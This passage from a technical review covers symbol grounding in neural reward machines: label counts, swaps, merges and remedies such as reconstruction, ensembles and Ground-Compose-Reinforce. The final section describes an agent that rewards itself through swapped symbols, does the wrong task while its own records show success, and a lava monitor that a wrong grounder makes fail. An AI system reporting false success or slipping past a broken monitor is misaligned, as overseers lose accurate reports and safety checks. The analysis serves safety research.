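If the grounder keeps learning on the second task, it can correct the swap. Suppose it gives the correct symbol a probability of only 0.01 on each image of the trace a, b, and so predicts success with a probability of 0.0001. A reward then produces a strong correction, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each correct symbol's score is −0.99, close to its largest possible size of 1. The swap is dangerous when the grounder is frozen or used where no true reward is available.

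### How few labels are enough

In "visit a and b", labeling one image of a rules out swapping the two symbols, because the other target must be b. In "visit a, b and c", the designer must label two of the three targets. In general, k interchangeable targets need k − 1 labels.

Elimination does not work for symbols that the grounder can merge. The formula "a, then b" does not mention c, d or e. Even if c is labeled, the grounder can still map both d and e to c, so each of the three needs its own label. Formulas that mention these symbols can replace the labels. The table gives the smallest number of labels needed for five symbols, assuming the agent has seen every possible trace and the grounder treats all images of a symbol alike.

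| Task | To settle the symbols in the formula | To settle all five | To settle all five if something else rules out merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Visit a, b and c | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| a, then b | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Visit a and b, avoid c and d | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| a, then b, avoid c and d | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These are lower limits. If doors look different from one another, the grounder may need several labeled doors. One labeled empty cell helps with the other empty cells only if the network generalizes.

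Labels are most effective early in training. In the earlier two-image example, x and y are the grounder's probabilities that images 1 and 2 show a. Training on the reward alone from x = 0.45 and y = 0.55 ends in the swap. A label on image 1 adds −ln x to the loss, and at this starting point that term pushes x up about 11 times as hard as the reward pushes it down.

If the same label arrives after the grounder has learned the swap, y is close to 1. The layer then predicts success with a probability of about 1 − x, so the combined loss is about −ln(1 − x) − ln x. This loss is lowest at x = 0.5, where the reward no longer pushes y in either direction, so training can stall halfway. Doubling the weight of the label moves the lowest point to x = 2/3. The reward then pushes y down, and training reverses the swap.

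A designer can also repair a swap after training by exchanging the grounder's two outputs, but the policy's inputs for the machine states "a visited" and "b visited" must then be exchanged too. When the agent learned "visit a and b" with swapped symbols, the machine entered the state "a visited" after the agent reached b, so the policy learned to head for a in that state. If the designer corrects only the grounder, the agent visits a, enters the state "a visited" and heads for a again.

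Marconato and colleagues describe a way to use a few labels more effectively. The network represents each symbol by a prototype, the average of a few labeled examples, and classifies new images by their distance to the prototypes. If the images of each symbol form separate clusters, one labeled example per symbol rules out as many consistent mistakes as full labeling. A large pretrained model could provide the labels instead of a person, but the survey warns that such models get some basic visual concepts wrong.

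Labels are not enough when the agent also has to learn the automaton, because it can recognize its symbols accurately and still learn the wrong rules, as the survey notes.

### Remedies beyond labeling

The survey compares several remedies, almost all tested on image classification without an agent. In the table, "worked" means the remedy prevented all shortcuts in those tests.

| Remedy | What it removes | Cost | Image tests | Tests with a learning policy |
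|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some symbol labels | Mistakes on the labeled symbols | Someone's time | Worked on digits, geometric patterns and rendered objects; failed on driving scenes | None cited |
| More tasks | Mistakes that change a reward in any task | Rewards for every task | Worked on digits | Pannacci and colleagues |
| Reconstruction loss | Merges | A second network | Worked on digits | None cited |
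| Processing objects separately | Confusion between objects in one input | A way to isolate the objects | Failed on geometric patterns | Two projects, combined with other aids |
| Ensemble | Nothing, but it reveals ambiguous symbols | Usually 5 to 10 networks | Expressed doubt better than comparable methods | None cited |

Adding tasks is the only one of these remedies that researchers have tested with an NRM's grounder and a policy learning together.

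**Reconstruction** trains a second network, the decoder, to redraw the input from the predicted symbols. If gems and empty cells share a symbol, the decoder receives the same input for both and cannot redraw both correctly, so the loss stays high. Marconato and colleagues (2023) express this as the condition that two different true symbols must never receive the same output. For "visit a and b", this condition reduces the number of fitting maps from 54 to 12. The map that swaps a and b remains, because the decoder can learn to draw a gem whenever it receives the symbol "pickaxe".

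In the grid world, a single symbol does not contain the robot's position, so the decoder needs additional inputs to redraw the whole grid. But if it receives the position and the items never move, it can draw everything without using the symbol, and the merge remains. Redrawing only the cell under the robot would avoid this problem. The survey considers reconstruction impractical for real driving scenes without additional information such as object outlines.

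A network is easier to train with contrastive learning, which pushes it to give the same symbol to altered copies of one image and different symbols to different images. This also discourages merges but does not guarantee that they won't happen. The alterations must not change the image's meaning. In the grid world, contrastive learning could also push the network to give different symbols to two images of empty cells, which should share one.

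**Even use of symbols.** Another method, which also needs few resources, rewards the grounder for using all its symbols about equally often. The survey reports that it failed on driving scenes and has no guarantee. It suits the robot's task particularly badly. When most cells are empty, a grounder can use its symbols more evenly by calling some empty cells "gem", and the reward doesn't penalize that mistake.

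The survey also suggests adding constraints that distinguish the confused symbols, though it cites no tests of this. With a reward machine, the designer can change the rewards without changing the formula. In "visit a and b", the machine could give 0.3 while the agent has visited only a and 0.4 while it has visited only b. A map that swaps a and b would then predict the wrong reward after the first visit, and the number of fitting maps would fall from 54 to 27. However, the agent might come to prefer visiting b first, or delay the second visit to keep collecting the smaller reward.

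**Separate processing.** An NRM's grounder already processes one image at a time, which rules out confusion between steps. An image with several relevant objects would have to be split further. The survey describes two projects in which an agent collects shapes on a grid and a network classifies each of the 25 cells separately. Neither had a problem with shortcuts. However, one also used pretrained shape detectors and the other had a model of the environment, so it is unclear how much classifying the cells separately helped.

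A single grounder is usually confident even when its symbols are swapped, but the grounders in an ensemble may disagree. For "visit a and b", each training run has an even chance of learning the swap, so the probability that five independent runs all agree is 1/16. The designer can train the grounders on the same saved episodes and compare them without labels. Disagreement reveals an ambiguity, but the networks may also agree on incorrect symbols because they share a bias.

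The survey describes a method called bears, which adds a loss term that encourages the members of an ensemble to find different solutions and then averages their outputs. The average is uncertain about the ambiguous symbols and confident about the others, so a person can see which symbols most need labels. According to the survey, choosing images to label this way works better than using a single model's uncertainty.

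The average of the members' beliefs would be a poor input for a policy. After the agent visits a, a correct member puts the machine in the state "a visited", and a member that swaps the two symbols puts it in "b visited". With equal numbers of both, the average gives each state a probability of one half. The average is the same after a visit to b, so the policy cannot tell which target is left. A designer could instead give the policy one member's belief and use the others only to find ambiguities.

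### Learning the symbols from labels first

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the agent learns what the symbols mean before it learns a task. It first trains a classifier on trajectories with a true label at every step. For a new task, it runs the reward machine on the classifier's outputs to compute its own rewards. It therefore needs labels but no rewards from the environment, which is the opposite of what an NRM needs.

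The experiments used two simulated environments. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with six randomly placed objects and five propositions for their colours and shapes. Its training data was 5,000 random trajectories of 100 steps, or about 2.5 million true-or-false labels. DrawerWorld has a robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. A person steered the arm through 350 trajectories. In both environments, a hand-written program supplied the labels.

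The agent trained on its own rewards, but its scores came from the true labels. In GeoGrid, it scored the maximum of 1.00 on visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in order, and on visiting three colours in order while avoiding triangles. It scored 0.94 on visiting all six objects in a set order of colours. In DrawerWorld, it scored 0.61 out of 1 on finding the green box, which might be in a closed drawer, and lifting it. The arm also learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, although no training trajectory involved deliberately handling more than one.

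Even with correct symbols, the arm scored 0 on all three of its tasks when it received only the rewards computed from the predicted symbols, because random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box. The successful agent also used the labeled data to estimate how close it was to making each proposition true or false, and combined these estimates into a reward for progress on any task.

Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) object in *PlatoLTL* that this approach needs a labeled dataset, trains a separate policy for each task and overlooks cases where the parts of a combined goal must be achieved in a certain order. Their method avoids the dataset by assuming the labeling function is given, so it does not solve the grounding problem.

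The 2.5 million labels are not comparable with the four that are enough for "visit a and b". The figure of four applies to a grounder that has already learned from rewards to separate the images, and the GeoGrid experiment did not test how few labels would be enough. A natural next experiment would combine the two approaches by training the grounder on rewards, labeling a few images and then letting the agent reward itself on new tasks.

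### When a wrong symbol becomes a wrong specification

While the grounder and the policy learn together, the environment still provides the true reward. A wrong symbol may give the policy a poor memory of its progress, but the agent is not rewarded for completing the wrong task. It can be if the learned symbols later determine the reward. For example, if the grounder swaps a and b, an agent that rewards itself for "a, then b" will learn to visit b and then a, and its own records will show perfect success.

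One baseline in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* used a network that predicted each task's rewards directly, without separate symbols. In DrawerWorld, the agent earned high rewards according to this network but almost none according to the true labels. The cause was a poor reward model, not a swap, but a swap would also go unnoticed if only the agent's own return were checked.

Monitors and constraints carry the same risk. Suppose a grounder was trained on the task of visiting the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, and a designer reuses it in a monitor that is meant to stop the robot before it enters lava. The grounder is equally likely to have assigned the three names in any of six ways, and only two of them label the lava correctly. In two out of three cases, the monitor would stop the robot before it reached the pickaxe or the door and let it enter the lava.

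Marconato and colleagues write that shortcuts in single-task reinforcement learning only rename symbols and do not merge them. This is true of targets, but shortcuts can merge forbidden items. A lava monitor built on a grounder that has merged gems with lava would also stop the robot from fetching a gem.

Formal verification does not guarantee that the grounder has learned the right meanings. A proof that the robot never enters a cell labeled "lava" applies only to the grounder's labels, and the grounder may label real lava as something else. Further training can also spread an old mistake. In an example from the survey, a car's network has confused pedestrians with red lights and then learns a new rule about stop signs. Since all three require the car to stop, the network may confuse stop signs with the other two.

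According to the survey, existing remedies treat all shortcuts as equally harmful, although some confusions are much more dangerous than others. A designer with few labels can therefore start by labeling the symbols that the next use depends on. For the lava monitor, labeling lava is enough, even if the symbols for the pickaxe and the door remain swapped.
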